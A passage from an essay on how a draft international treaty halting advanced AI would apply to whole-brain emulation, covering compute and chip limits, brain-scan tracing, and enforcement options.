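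The training limits reach emulation in an unexpected way. Copying a scan isn't training, but the draft counts any process that adjusts a system's parameters by a learning method. Developers would certainly do that while fitting the model, and an emulated person who could form memories might go on doing it all day. At full speed, 20,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Even if they worked at only 1% of that rate, she would pass the 10²⁴ limit in

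10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁷ per second) = 5 million seconds,

or about 58 days. Read literally, the draft would allow her to exist for two months and then forbid her to learn anything more. Its drafters presumably had nothing of the kind in mind, and a real treaty would have to say whether living counts as training.

The limit on chips looks sturdier. It restricts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, or about 15 bytes for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. According to Asimov Press, the Fudan simulation's average of 600 synapses per neuron was five to ten times too low, so real neurons average at least 3,000. Storing one byte per synapse would take about 260 terabytes, some 200 times the limit. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, which steadily weakens any threshold for AI. Scher and colleagues use an estimate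 that the computation needed falls by a factor of about three every year. An emulation that has to store the state of every synapse can't shrink in the same way. If the treaty's inspectors could find clusters of more than 16 chips, they could probably find one that held a human emulation.

Aguirre's caps on operation would suit emulation better than the draft's limits on training, because a copied mind needs most of its computing power after it is finished. An emulated expert would also combine the three qualities he wants to keep apart, a combination that he observes makes humans so effective. But he describes an AI system as one that learns from data to do tasks without explicit instructions. An emulated person's lawyer could argue that this doesn't cover her, because she learned her profession as a biological human, before she was emulated. Strict liability would raise another question,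 because a company might have to pay for crimes that she freely chose to commit.

Neither plan would directly stop anyone from scanning a brain, because microscopes and hard drives contain few AI chips and the draft leaves medical and other specialised research alone. Tracing the images would be easier to detect because it takes so much computing. At PATHFINDER's speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, tracing a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would take about 200,000 copies of the program ten years. If each copy occupied one chip, tracing would take more computing than running the emulation, and inspectors would ask about it. Much faster software would make tracing harder to detect, so a joint ban would still need its own clause on scanning human brains.

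Connectomics and brain-inspired AI appear in the draft treaty's notes as fields that could be restricted later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Leaving them legal at first keeps open the plan favoured by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which people enhanced through uploading might solve the problem of AI safety. A joint ban would rule out that plan, so supporters of a long halt would have to decide whether the dangers of emulations outweigh the help they might give with AI safety.

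Governments would have time after signing a treaty to decide how to enforce it. Human emulation is decades away by most accounts, and a validated emulation of a fly or a mouse would give some warning. So few people work in the field that inspectors could interview all of them, and governments could pay them to do other neuroscience for less than $75 million a year. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

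If emulation suddenly became more feasible, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately add it to the restricted research, but only for 30 days. Both the United States and China would have to agree to extend the restriction.
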